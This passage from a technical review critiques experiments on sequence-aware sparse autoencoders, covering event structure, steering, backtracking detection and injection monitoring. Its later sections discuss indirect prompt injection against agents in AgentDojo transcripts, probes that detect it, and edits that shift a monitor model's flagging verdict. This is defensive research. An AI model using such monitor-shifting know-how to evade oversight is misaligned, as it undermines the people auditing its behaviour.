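The natural control is a plain running average of the raw activations or of an ordinary SAE's codes. Lubana and colleagues don't report one in the preprint, conference paper or appendices. Some of their experiments include raw activations, which helps a little.

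### The path of a story

The simplest experiment used children's stories of up to 100 tokens. Lubana and colleagues plotted the codes of successive tokens with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together, and joined them into a path. They then measured the path's tortuosity, usually defined as its length divided by the distance between its ends.

In the conference version, Lubana and colleagues report tortuosity for a story about a boy who finds a case of jewels. It was 2.8 for the predictive codes, 76.9 for the raw activations, and between 86.9 and 1,069 for the other codes. The highest value, for BatchTopK, could simply mean that the path happened to end near its start. Lubana and colleagues compare the predictive codes' smooth path to "temporal straightening", an effect that neuroscientists have observed in recordings from people following stories.

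But a running average of meaningless vectors is also smooth. A path through 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length has 99 steps, each as long as the distance between the path's ends, so its tortuosity is 99. If each vector is replaced with the average of all the vectors so far, the tortuosity falls to about 4.6. The steps shrink quickly because each new vector changes the average less, and the hundredth changes it by only about 1%. This calculation leaves out UMAP, which distorts distances, but it shows that a drop from 76.9 to 2.8 needn't have anything to do with the story.

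Lubana and colleagues also sorted the tokens of each story into nested clusters of similar codes. In the story about the jewels, clustering by BatchTopK codes put the seven occurrences of "and" together. Clustering by predictive codes put each "and" with the words around it, so the clusters roughly matched stages of the story. The two kinds of code do emphasise different things, but a running average would also group a word with its neighbours.

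### Stories with known events

For a more quantitative test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes, most of them under 150 tokens, and label the events. In one story, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types a Python program. The researchers subtracted the mean code, then computed the average cosine similarity for pairs of tokens from the same event and for pairs from different events.

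| Code | Same event | Different events |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 0.3 | about 0.2 |
| TopK | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BatchTopK | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| TFA, novel | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| TFA, predictive | 0.56 | −0.04 |

(The conference paper appears to have the labels of the last two rows reversed. The order here agrees with its written conclusion that predictive codes are the most similar within an event.)

The gap of 0.60 for predictive codes could reflect proximity rather than event structure, because tokens from the same event are closer together in the text. Suppose a story is divided arbitrarily into three "events" of 40 tokens each, and random vectors replace its activations. A running average of these vectors that keeps 95% of its previous value at each token would have an average similarity of about 0.55 within events and 0.13 between them. Subtracting each story's mean first changes these figures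 to roughly 0.4 and −0.2, a gap of about 0.6.

A fairer comparison would use pairs of tokens separated by the same distance, such as ten tokens, with some pairs inside an event and others spanning a boundary between events. A running average of random vectors would give both kinds of pair the same similarity, so any difference would have to come from the text. Lubana and colleagues don't report this comparison. The stories also make the task fairly easy, because a switch from prose to Python changes the format as well as the event.

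Some evidence suggests that TFA does more than take a fixed average. With the 95% running average, old material would still make up half of the state about 14 tokens after a new event began, so the boundaries between events would blur. TFA's attention can give the old event little weight, and in the examples that Lubana and colleagues plot, the attention weights form blocks that match parts of the story.

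Their closest experiment to an averaging control uses the version of TFA that reconstructs activations from the predictive code alone. Its codes also formed blocks and event-like clusters, but the paths were much more winding and the clusters less clear. Attention over earlier tokens is therefore enough to produce some event structure, and training it alongside a novel code makes that structure cleaner. The prediction-only version also has to represent as much of the current token as it can, which probably makes its codes vary more from token to token. Because its attention is also trained, this experiment doesn't test how a plain average would perform.

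In the remaining story experiment, Lubana and colleagues added random noise to the activations before encoding them. As the noise increased, the blocks in the similarity maps of the predictive codes merged into larger ones. TFA's reconstructions of the clean activations worsened more slowly than those of the ordinary SAEs, whose explained variance eventually fell to about zero.

This noise is severe. If its standard deviation is 0.02 in each of an activation's 2,304 numbers, its total length is about 0.96, while the average activation has length 1. But averaging is a standard way to remove noise. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging over 25 tokens reduces its length to a fifth, or about 0.19. TFA's robustness is useful, but I would expect it from any method that pools many tokens, and it doesn't show that the surviving blocks are events.

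Luo and colleagues' subject probes did better on averaged BatchTopK codes than on single-token ones. This shows that an ordinary SAE's codes can contain slow information that comparisons between single tokens don't reveal. The same may be true of information about events.

### Slow and fast signal

Lubana and colleagues next asked which part of the activations each code resembles. They split each story's activations into a slow part and a fast part with a Fourier transform, which writes a sequence as a sum of regular waves. For example, the sequence (5, 3, 5, 3) is the sum of a constant part (4, 4, 4, 4) and a part that changes sign at every token (1, −1, 1, −1).

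The fastest wave that a sequence of tokens can contain repeats every two tokens. The cutoff was a tenth of that frequency, so the slow part consists of waves that take at least 20 tokens to repeat. The slow part held about half of the signal.

To compare this with a code, the researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA). They made one table of the similarities between all pairs of tokens according to the slow part, and another according to the code. If $K$ and $L$ are the two tables after centring, which removes whatever all tokens share, then

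$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{s,t} K_{st} L_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} K_{st}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t} L_{st}^2}}$$

CKA is 1 if the tables have the same pattern, even when the vectors behind them have different numbers of entries.

| Compared with | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA, novel | TFA, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

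TFA's clear separation of slow from fast information is the best quantitative evidence that the split works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that TFA has discovered something about language. A running average that keeps 90% of its previous value retains 86% of a wave that repeats every 100 tokens, but only 5% of one that repeats every two. The output of any averaging method would therefore resemble the slow part, and the remainder would resemble the fast part.

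The table also doesn't support the stronger claim that ordinary SAEs capture only the fast part, because their similarity to the slow part is lower but not close to zero. A code that kept everything would resemble both parts to some extent, so without a column for the raw activations it's hard to say how much slow information the SAEs lost.

The slow part may also contain less information about the story than its size suggests. A story's average activation has zero frequency, so it belongs to the slow part unless the researchers subtracted it first. The reconstruction results imply that a shared average makes up about half of the squared length of activations on stories. Centring should remove most of this average's effect on CKA. If so, the 0.75 describes only the smaller remainder, which changes over the story.

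### Sentences that mislead the reader

"The old man the boat" is a garden-path sentence, one that leads readers towards the wrong grammatical structure. Most people take "the old man" to mean an elderly man, then can't find a verb. In the correct reading, "the old" means old people and "man" is a verb meaning "to crew".

Lubana and colleagues clustered the codes of such sentences. In their examples, predictive codes grouped "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while the clusters from ordinary SAEs suggested the misleading reading.

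They then had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences of 20 to 40 tokens, each with a clearer counterpart. Some counterparts changed the subject, as in "The sailors man the boat", and others added a comma, turning "The old train the young fight" into "The old train, the young fight". The researchers averaged the codes within the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, then measured the similarity between these averages.

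Their prediction depends on language models reading from left to right. At "man", the model hasn't yet seen "the boat", so both readings are still possible. They argue that if the code holds both readings, the verb should be about as similar to the subject in ambiguous sentences as in clear ones, and more similar to the object than to the subject in both kinds of sentence. The table gives the values for the two sets of sentences in the same order throughout.

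| Code | Verb and subject | Verb and object |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 and 0.26 | 0.96 and 0.77 |
| TopK | 0.09 and 0.38 | 0.78 and 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.05 and 0.44 | 0.77 and 0.77 |
| TFA, novel | −0.06 and 0.29 | 0.25 and 0.52 |
| TFA, predictive | 0.47 and 0.44 | 0.85 and 0.79 |

The predictive code is the only one that barely changes between the sets. Lubana and colleagues conclude that it captures the dynamics a model needs to parse these sentences, but a code that ignored grammar altogether would also barely change. In both sets, every code puts the verb closer to the object than to the subject. By that standard the ordinary SAEs also find the correct grouping, so the averages don't support the contrast in the clustering examples.

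Plain averaging, which uses no grammar, can reproduce the predicted pattern. Suppose the five words of "The old man the boat" have perpendicular activations of equal length, and the code for each word is the average of the activations before it. The first word has nothing before it, so its code is zero. The code for the verb "man" is the average of the activations of "The" and "old", and it has a similarity of 0.71 to the subject phrase and 0.79 to the object phrase. The clearer sentence "The sailors man the boat" has the same number of words, so it gives the same figures. In both sentences, the verb is closer to the object than to the subject.

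Similarity is also a limited guide to a parse, which identifies the verb, its subject and its object. Cosine similarity gives only one number for each pair of words, so it doesn't show whether a noun is the verb's subject or its object. The activation for "man" doesn't change after the model reads "the boat", so any resolution of the ambiguity has to appear in later activations. A probe on the code at "boat" could test for it directly by predicting whether "man" was a noun or a verb.

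### A map learned from a random walk

The model already knows the usual meanings of the words in stories and sentences. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, designed a task in which those meanings don't help. They assign unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" to the points of a graph, take a random walk along its connections, and list each word they reach. The model has to work out from the list which words are neighbours.

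Lubana and colleagues used a three-by-three grid and walks of 500 tokens. They plotted the codes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The raw activations and the predictive codes both formed a picture of the grid, but the novel codes and the ordinary SAEs showed it only partly. For each plot of activations, the researchers used either the first and second components or the second and third, whichever showed the grid better.

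The comparison with raw activations shows that the SAEs blur a pattern that was visible before encoding. That pattern may have a simple origin. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post, attributes it to attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) that copy information from the previous token. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the graph, so each word's activation, averaged over many visits, contains a mixture of information from its neighbours.

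Three words in a row, A, B and C, show the effect. Their vectors start perpendicular and of length 1, so all similarities between them are zero. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbours gives A + B, B + (A + C)/2 and C + B. The similarity between A and B rises to 0.87, and the similarity between the two ends, A and C, rises to 0.50, so the distances now reflect the order of the row. The post describes the same operation on 16 random vectors assigned to a four-by-four grid, where one round of mixing was enough for PCA to show the grid.

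Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B supported this account. Disabling the 32 heads that attended most to the previous token broke up the grid and reduced the probability the model gave to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.30. Disabling 32 induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it, reduced the probability to about 0.40 but left the grid intact. A clear picture of the graph therefore doesn't ensure that the model can use it. Disabling 32 random heads had little effect.

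If one round of averaging can create a grid from random vectors, TFA's additional averaging could easily sharpen one. But this explanation is incomplete, as acknowledged in the post, because the heads that copy the previous token work from the start, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model walks that mixed two competing graphs and found both layouts at once in perpendicular sets of directions. They also changed the model's activations to shift its preference between the graphs, and concluded that models both copy local transitions and infer some of the overall structure. Whether TFA adds anything to the raw activations is a separate question, and comparing it with a running average would help to answer it.

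Lubana and colleagues also used the graph for their only experiment that changes what the model does. They took the part of the final token's representation that shows its position on the grid and replaced it with the same part from a different word. A successful edit should make the model predict neighbours of the new word. Edits with the predictive code succeeded for four of the nine words.

A merely smooth average wouldn't move the predictions this way, so the predictive code must contain some information that the model can use about its place in the walk. Lubana and colleagues report in the main text that no other code allowed such edits, but they add in the appendix that two of the four words also responded to edits of the novel code. They give no success rate for the same edit on raw activations. The edit may also work by supplying the identity of the word just read, which induction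 heads could use to look up that word's earlier successors without using the grid.

### Users and assistants

The dialogue experiment used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 UltraChat conversations. The activations came from the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, but TFA and the SAEs were trained on the base model, so the experiment also tested whether they transfer. In a UMAP plot, only the predictive codes clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and they also progressed smoothly from early to late positions. For one conversation, the path of the predictive codes had a tortuosity (a measure of how much a path winds) of 2.0, compared with 24.8 for raw activations and 26.5 to 32.2 for the other codes.

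Most of these conversations contained only one exchange within the first 350 tokens. The user's tokens came before the assistant's, so a code that recorded only position would separate the two roles fairly well. An average over all earlier tokens does record position, because it changes quickly at the start of a text and more slowly later. Longer chats would distinguish a code for position from a code for the speaker, which should return to the same region whenever the user speaks again. Lubana and colleagues included a few conversations with up to four turns but report no accuracy for identifying the speaker.

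The story and graph experiments gave similar results when repeated on Llama-3.1-8B, although the SAEs in that comparison hadn't finished training. Smooth paths also appeared in computer code. These results make it less likely that the patterns are specific to one model or one kind of text, but they don't rule out averaging as the cause, because averaging would produce similar patterns across models and texts too.

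### Whole codes and single features

None of these experiments identifies a feature for a new event, a verb or an assistant's turn. They all compare whole codes, using measures that don't change when all the codes are rotated together. For example, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of zero. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose similarity is still zero, although each entry is now a mixture of the original two. Rotation preserves the cosine similarities and distances between codes, and therefore the clusters, the CKA scores and the shapes in the PCA plots. A predictive code could therefore pass all these tests even if no single entry had a meaning.

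Lubana and colleagues argue that a feature is better thought of as a curve or surface along which activations move as a text unfolds, and suggest that a single entry may be the wrong thing to look for. The graph edits fit this view, because they changed a position in a plane found by PCA rather than the strength of one dictionary entry. In that experiment the researchers already knew the grid's layout, so they could tell what each position meant. With ordinary text, someone would first have to find out what a position on the curve means.

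## Do the features help to detect or steer what a model does?

Someone who audits training data or monitors an AI agent needs features that work better than simpler tools. Researchers have tried sequence-aware SAEs on four such tasks: finding out what human raters prefer, steering a model's output, spotting changes of plan in reasoning, and detecting malicious instructions in text that an agent reads. For most of these tasks, the obvious alternative is a probe or a steering vector built directly from raw activations, without an SAE.

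### What human raters preferred

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public collection of such pairs, some of which concern harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues used a T-SAE to compare the chosen and rejected answers in 1,000 samples. They averaged each feature's strength over an answer's tokens, then ranked the features by how much higher this average was in rejected answers than in chosen ones.

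Several of the top 15 features were unsurprising, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others seemed to have little to do with harm, including "legal and formal language", "transition words and phrases" and "quotes and speech". When the researchers read the pairs in which two of these features differed most, the rejected answer was much longer every time. They then found that rejected answers averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8, a difference far too large to be chance.

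The reason is that both answers in a pair are often bad. One complies with a harmful request at length, the other is a short reply that doesn't help, and raters prefer the short one. In one pair, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works. The rejected answer explains it, and the chosen answer only offers to talk about it. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to give short, unhelpful answers.

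This is useful to know about a dataset, but the T-SAE supplied only part of it. No feature had a label about length, so the researchers had to work out the pattern from examples, and a simple token count would have revealed it directly. The features also hint at why the lengths differ. Because the strengths are averages, an answer doesn't score higher just for being longer, so the long answers must also use more formal language and more quotations. Testing whether raters object to length itself would require comparing pairs of similar length.

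Bhalla and colleagues contrast these results with those of a Matryoshka SAE, which highlighted features such as "specific bicycle components" and "references to ecosystem dynamics and environmental conditions". Those labels look irrelevant, but the T-SAE's own top 15 also includes "varied text concepts" in first place, "the word the", "phone numbers" and "programming concepts". The ranking uses raw differences, which favours features with large strengths, and the comparison depends on reading two lists of automatically generated labels. It includes no simpler method, such as comparing how often each word appears in chosen and rejected answers.

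### Why a lasting feature might suit steering

Steering usually adds the same vector to the activation at every token. If a feature represents medical writing and is normally active throughout a medical text, the steered activations should resemble ones the model already produces. But adding the direction of a feature that normally fires on one word creates activations that the model rarely produces, as if that word belonged at every position. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why steering with ordinary SAE features often makes a model repeat a token.

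They tested the idea on Gemma-2-2B with 30 features from each of three SAEs: their T-SAE, their own Matryoshka SAE, and a public Matryoshka SAE from Neuronpedia. At each of nine settings from 10 to 15,000, they increased the feature's strength, decoded the result, and added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so the net change is the increase in strength times the feature's direction. Llama-3.3-70B gave each output two scores from 0 to 3, one for whether it contained the concept and one for coherence, and the researchers checked its grading by hand.

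The T-SAE had the best trade-off between the two grades, and its features worked over a wider range of steering strengths. When the researchers steered the model strongly with a T-SAE feature for medical case reports, it still wrote about a 42-year-old smoker's chest X-ray. With the corresponding Matryoshka feature, it produced a long string of repeated digits.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The method reserves the first fifth of the dictionary for high-level features, but seven of the T-SAE features in the published list fall outside it, including those for vaccines, smells and metastasis. The contrastive loss therefore never trained these seven, about a quarter of the steered features, to stay steady. One feature in the high-level group is labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", which sounds more like a spelling pattern than a lasting topic.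 Scoring the two groups separately would show whether steadiness matters.

The tests also differed slightly among the three SAEs. The researchers tried to match features by topic, but the judge graded each output against the description of that SAE's own feature. It is easier to write about "book titles and authors" than about "references to books in a series or trilogies", the nearest feature in the public SAE. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow descriptions may have lowered the public SAE's score. In addition, a strength of 100 means the same push in two SAEs only if their direction vectors have the same length. If the T-SAE's vectors were shorter, that alone would make its features seem more forgiving of high strengths.

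Bhalla and colleagues compared the T-SAE only with other SAEs. They left out a standard alternative, which is to average the activations on medical texts, subtract the average on other texts, and steer with the difference. They cite earlier studies that found SAEs unhelpful for steering, including one in which, according to its title, simple baselines beat SAEs. They didn't measure the gap between SAEs and simpler methods, and unless that gap was small to begin with, their result doesn't show that the T-SAE narrows or closes it.

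### Choosing the best strength for each feature

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,000 features from each of their SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk, which reconstructs the average activation of a passage, got the highest steering score. This fits the same intuition, since adding a vector to every token shifts the passage's average by that vector, and Mean-Chunk's directions describe shifts in the average.

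They scaled every direction to length 1, which removes the problem of unequal vectors. For each feature, the model continued a prompt by up to 32 tokens, once without steering and once at each of five strengths. If none of these changed the text, they tried stronger pushes until one did or they reached a limit. A judge model compared each steered text with the unsteered one and gave two scores from 0 to 100: *C*, for movement towards the concept, and *H*, for how much coherence remained. The combined score was

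$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

An unchanged text has *C* = 50 and *H* = 100, so it scores 50. A feature's final result is its highest score at any strength.

Taking the highest score across strengths inflates the results. Suppose a direction has nothing to do with its description, and its scores at five strengths scatter randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the five will average about 62, so a score above 50 doesn't show that steering works. A feature that pushes the text away from its concept also gets at least 50 if the weakest push leaves the text unchanged. The bias applies to every SAE, but it raises scores most where they vary most. Choosing the strength on some prompts and scoring it on others would avoid the problem.

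The formula also penalizes broken text only lightly. An output that is entirely about the concept but unusable has *C* = 100 and *H* = 0, and scores 70, well above an unchanged output. Outputs are limited to 32 new tokens, which leaves little room for the text to become incoherent.

Here too, a better label can raise the score without any change in the feature, because the test measures how well a feature's effect matches its label. The labelling model was told to read whole passages and summarise their topic, style or purpose, not to look for a trigger word. That suits a chunk-level feature, but a token-level feature for the word "however" might get a label such as "academic argument". Steering with it would then fail to produce the labelled concept even if it reliably produced "however". As in the T-SAE study, the reported comparison is between SAEs and doesn't include a steering vector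 made from raw activations.

### Detecting backtracking

Backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another, would be useful to identify because it indicates that the model has detected a problem. The simplest way to find it is to search for particular phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026), a study of whether language models represent being on the right track, counts a solution as backtracking if it contains any of 13 expressions, such as "Wait", "Hmm" or "I made a mistake". By that rule, 1,584 of 4,550 attempts at competition maths questions contained backtracking.

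A phrase list will miss a change of plan that isn't stated in the model's output, and it will wrongly count "wait" in a sentence about waiting for a bus. A feature is worth having if it does better on such cases. But if the labels in a test come from a phrase list, a feature that only detects "wait" will score very well.

*Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* reports that temporal crosscoders, whose codes cover several tokens at once, detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. Both figures are relative, so the 40% could be a rise from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%, and it is an improvement only if false alarms didn't rise too. The advantage may come from features for a failed step followed by a new attempt, or equally from features for a two-word phrase such as "But wait". The comparison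 with conventional SAEs doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the crosscoder outperforms a phrase list or a probe on raw activations.

### When a reasoning feature is really a word feature

There is good reason to suspect that features respond to phrases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined per-token SAEs for six language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked reasoning and ordinary text. Earlier studies had used this kind of contrast to identify "reasoning features".

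They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature. If a feature represented reasoning, adding "wait" or "let" to a news story should not activate it. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features responded, counting increases in average strength as small as 0.2 standard deviations. For their main models, 23% to 66% of features rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect.

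A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, put the remaining features through a harder test. It looked at the text that activated a feature and guessed what the feature was detecting. It then wrote text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid what it had guessed. It had up to ten rounds to find text without reasoning that activated the feature, or reasoning that did not. None of the 248 features tested this way passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

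Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. A cue word varies little, so it has a single direction, while the reasoning around it varies more and may be spread thinly over many directions. Suppose the cue contributes 1 along its direction and the reasoning contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others. Both contributions have a total length of 1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With an L1 penalty of α = 0.3 and non-overlapping features, the SAE sets any component below 0.15 to zero and reduces larger ones by 0.15. It therefore keeps the cue at a strength of 0.85 and removes all of the reasoning.

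The calculation assumes that no single direction represents the reasoning, which is part of what we want to find out. The adversarial test is also very strict, since a persistent opponent could probably fool most detectors, including useful ones. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, but their test doesn't address that possibility. It does show that a difference between two sets of texts doesn't prove that a feature represents reasoning.

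In a small follow-up, they steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three of the features, adding each at twice its maximum strength. None improved accuracy on either of two benchmarks. On AIME, a maths competition, accuracy was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of the GPQA results are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the steering probably damaged the model's ability to answer. They tested only one strength, so there is little evidence about how weaker steering would affect accuracy.

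### Removing the cue words

Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with a test that separates the idea of backtracking from the words that usually express it. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without any of the usual phrases, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the common cue "wait" but doesn't describe a change of plan.

The researchers had a language model write 500 passages for each of five relations, including backtracking, planning, and cause and effect. For each relation, they used 400 passages to find the feature in each SAE that best picked it out. They used ordinary documents to set a threshold at which that feature would give false alarms at most 5% of the time. They then prepared three versions of each of the remaining 100 passages: the original, a rewrite that kept the relation but removed the cue words, and a rewrite that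 kept certain cue words but removed the relation.

On the original passages, the T-SAE had the best detection rate averaged over the five relations. On backtracking passages without cue words, Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66%, while the features from both token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and the T-SAE, detected less than 5%. The T-SAE evidently still relied on particular words, even though its features are steadier.

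Wang and colleagues combine results on the two rewritten versions into one score, the average of the share of cue-free passages detected and the share of cue-only passages correctly ignored. A detector that never fires would score 50%, because it would detect none of the cue-free passages and ignore all of the cue-only ones. Over all five relations, BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the T-SAE 25.9%, both below that baseline. The T-SAE's two shares add up to only 51.8%, so it fired on at least 48% of the passages that contained cue words but no reasoning relation. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, which reconstructs its own passage and predicts a neighbouring one, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better than the baseline but far from reliable.

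The test was harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The cue-free passages leave out words on which the BatchTopK and T-SAE features had fired, and the cue-only passages deliberately include such words. Nobody identified and removed the patterns that activate Mean-Chunk's feature. Wang and colleagues reasonably defend the design by arguing that real examples of reasoning often lack obvious cue words. But the test doesn't establish that Mean-Chunk's feature represents backtracking, since the feature could respond to something like a story about an obstacle. The counterexample search that Ma and colleagues used would be a good way to check.

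The scoring rule accounts for some of the token-level SAEs' trouble. A document's score was the feature's highest strength at any token, so a single "wait" could produce a high score. When Wang and colleagues averaged the token-level codes over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, BatchTopK correctly ignored 24 percentage points more of the cue-only backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the originals. The T-SAE's results changed by at most five points. Averaging after encoding therefore doesn't reproduce Mean-Chunk's gains from averaging before encoding, at least for these features.

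The passages also describe backtracking rather than come from a model that is backtracking, so a feature that recognises a hiker turning round at a broken bridge may not fire when a model discards a faulty proof. The test doesn't include a probe trained on the average raw activation of each passage. Such a probe would have the same input as Mean-Chunk, and with 400 labelled examples available, it is the most important comparison for anyone who only wants a detector.

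### Remembering a prompt injection

AI agents read emails, web pages and other text that an attacker may have written. In an indirect prompt injection, that text contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. The agent may not act on them until hundreds of tokens later. Luo and colleagues tested whether the Persistent SAE, whose features have a decaying memory, keeps a trace of the injection in that memory as the agent processes later tokens.

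The transcripts came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated banking, travel and office settings. The agent was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers then ran the transcripts through a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and recorded its activations. The experiment therefore measures what Gemma retains from the transcripts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show what the agent represented when it made its decisions.

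The researchers trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text to tell attacked transcripts from clean ones, then applied it without retraining to tokens up to 350 positions later. All of the attacks in the data had failed, which matters because in a successful attack the agent might transfer money to a stranger, and a probe could detect that transfer even if no trace of the injection remained.

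At the end of the untrusted text, the Persistent SAE's fast features and the ordinary SAEs gave the clearest signal. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features kept more of the signal. This is the best controlled of the detection studies because the comparison included a probe on raw activations.

The memory itself can't explain a signal that lasts 350 tokens, unless some features decay far more slowly than the published examples, whose half-lives are about 8 tokens at most. Luo and colleagues suggest that the same slow features also keep firing because the language model's activations still reflect the earlier text. The later text could also prolong the signal, since an agent that resists an attack may mention the suspicious instruction or change its next step, which would keep the transcript different from a clean one.

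A fixed probe is also a hard test for raw activations. It may have failed at 200 tokens because the information was gone, or because the model had come to represent it along a different direction. A second probe, trained at 200 tokens, would distinguish between these explanations. A running average of raw activations would be another fair baseline, especially since averaged BatchTopK codes carried more subject information than the Persistent SAE's states in the same researchers' earlier test.

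A monitor may not need a lasting feature. If a probe gives a high score at the end of a malicious email, a program can store that score and keep the alarm on. Checking many positions would produce more false alarms, so the threshold would have to rise, but this method is so easy that a lasting feature should have to outperform it. A lasting feature would be more valuable if it showed whether the injection was still affecting the agent, which requires activations from the agent itself.

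### Changing the monitor's answer

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. So Luo and colleagues also cut each transcript off at various distances after the untrusted text and asked Gemma-2-2B whether the transcript should be flagged for prompt injection. They edited the activation at the last token of the question. For each type of SAE feature, they took the 128 features with the largest probe weights and added up their directions, using those weights. They scaled the result to 10% of the activation's length, then either added it to the activation or subtracted it.

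Let $s$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", before conversion to probabilities. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{added}} - s_{\text{subtracted}}\right)$$

averaged over transcripts. If adding the vector gives −1.5 and subtracting it gives −2.5, then Δ is 0.5. The edit has moved the model towards "yes", although its answer is "no" in both cases.

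The slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance. Vectors from the ordinary SAEs had small or negative effects. This is evidence that the slow features' directions influence the monitor's judgement. But a direction that made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question would produce the same result. Repeating the edit with an unrelated question would test for this. The measure also doesn't show whether the monitor becomes more accurate, because pushing its answers towards "yes" on every transcript would flag the clean ones as well.

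The steering experiment does not include raw activations in the comparison, because its recipe builds vectors from SAE directions. The raw-activation probe also has a direction, which could easily have been used as a steering vector of the same length. Without that result, the experiment supports choosing slow features over other SAE features for this kind of edit, but not choosing an SAE over a plain steering vector.

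## How well do the evaluations support the claims?

Researchers who introduce a new SAE usually also choose its tests. They often measure how steady the features are, how well the code reconstructs activations, how easily a language model can describe a feature, and what a probe can predict from the code. An SAE can do well on any of these measures for reasons that have little to do with topic or meaning.

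### What the smoothness score rewards

In the formula for the smoothness score, $f_j(t)$ is the strength of feature *j* at token *t*. Each feature gets the value

$$\Delta_j = \max_{t \ge 2} \frac{|f_j(t) - f_j(t-1)|}{\|x_t - x_{t-1}\|}$$

for each text, and the score averages these values over active features and texts. Dividing by the movement of the activation makes allowance for places where the text itself changes sharply.

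Suppose a text has six tokens and the activation moves by a distance of 2 at every step.

| Feature | Strength at each token | Largest jump | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| C | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Feature A switches on once and stays on, as a topic feature should. Feature B flickers but gets the same score, because only the largest jump counts. Feature C flickers as much as B but scores ten times better than A or B because it is weak. The score also depends on the scale of the dictionary, since doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength would halve the score without changing the reconstruction.

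The T-SAE's training also directly affects what the score measures. If two neighbouring codes each have length *L* and their cosine similarity is *s*, the distance between them is $L\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. With *L* = 10, raising the similarity from 0.90 to 0.98 reduces the distance from 4.5 to 2. The contrastive loss raises that similarity, so a good score for the high-level group mostly confirms that the loss had its intended effect. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a plain squared difference, the group's score on Pythia-160M worsened by 0.07.

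### The dictionary as a whole is no steadier

Bhalla and colleagues used three fairer measures that cancel out a feature's strength. Two compare the power in a feature's fast and slow variation, and the third compares the feature with its own eight-token moving average. The table gives all four measures for Gemma-2-2B. Lower values mean steadier features.

| Measure | T-SAE, high-level | T-SAE, low-level | T-SAE, all | Matryoshka, all | BatchTopK, all |
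|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Fourier | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wavelet | 3.85 | 13.96 | 8.33 | 8.09 | 8.99 |
| Moving average | 3.17 | 8.21 | 5.42 | 5.59 | 6.22 |

The T-SAE's dictionary as a whole is about as steady as a Matryoshka SAE's, so the contrastive loss appears to sort features into a steady group and an unsteady one rather than make the dictionary steadier overall. That sorting can still be useful to someone who wants to look only at steady features. But the paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as recovering smoother features in general.

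### Opposite results on Pythia-160M

Even that sorting did not replicate when Luo and colleagues retrained the T-SAE on Pythia-160M. Bhalla and colleagues reported scores of 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the low-level ones, but the retrained T-SAE scored 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones.

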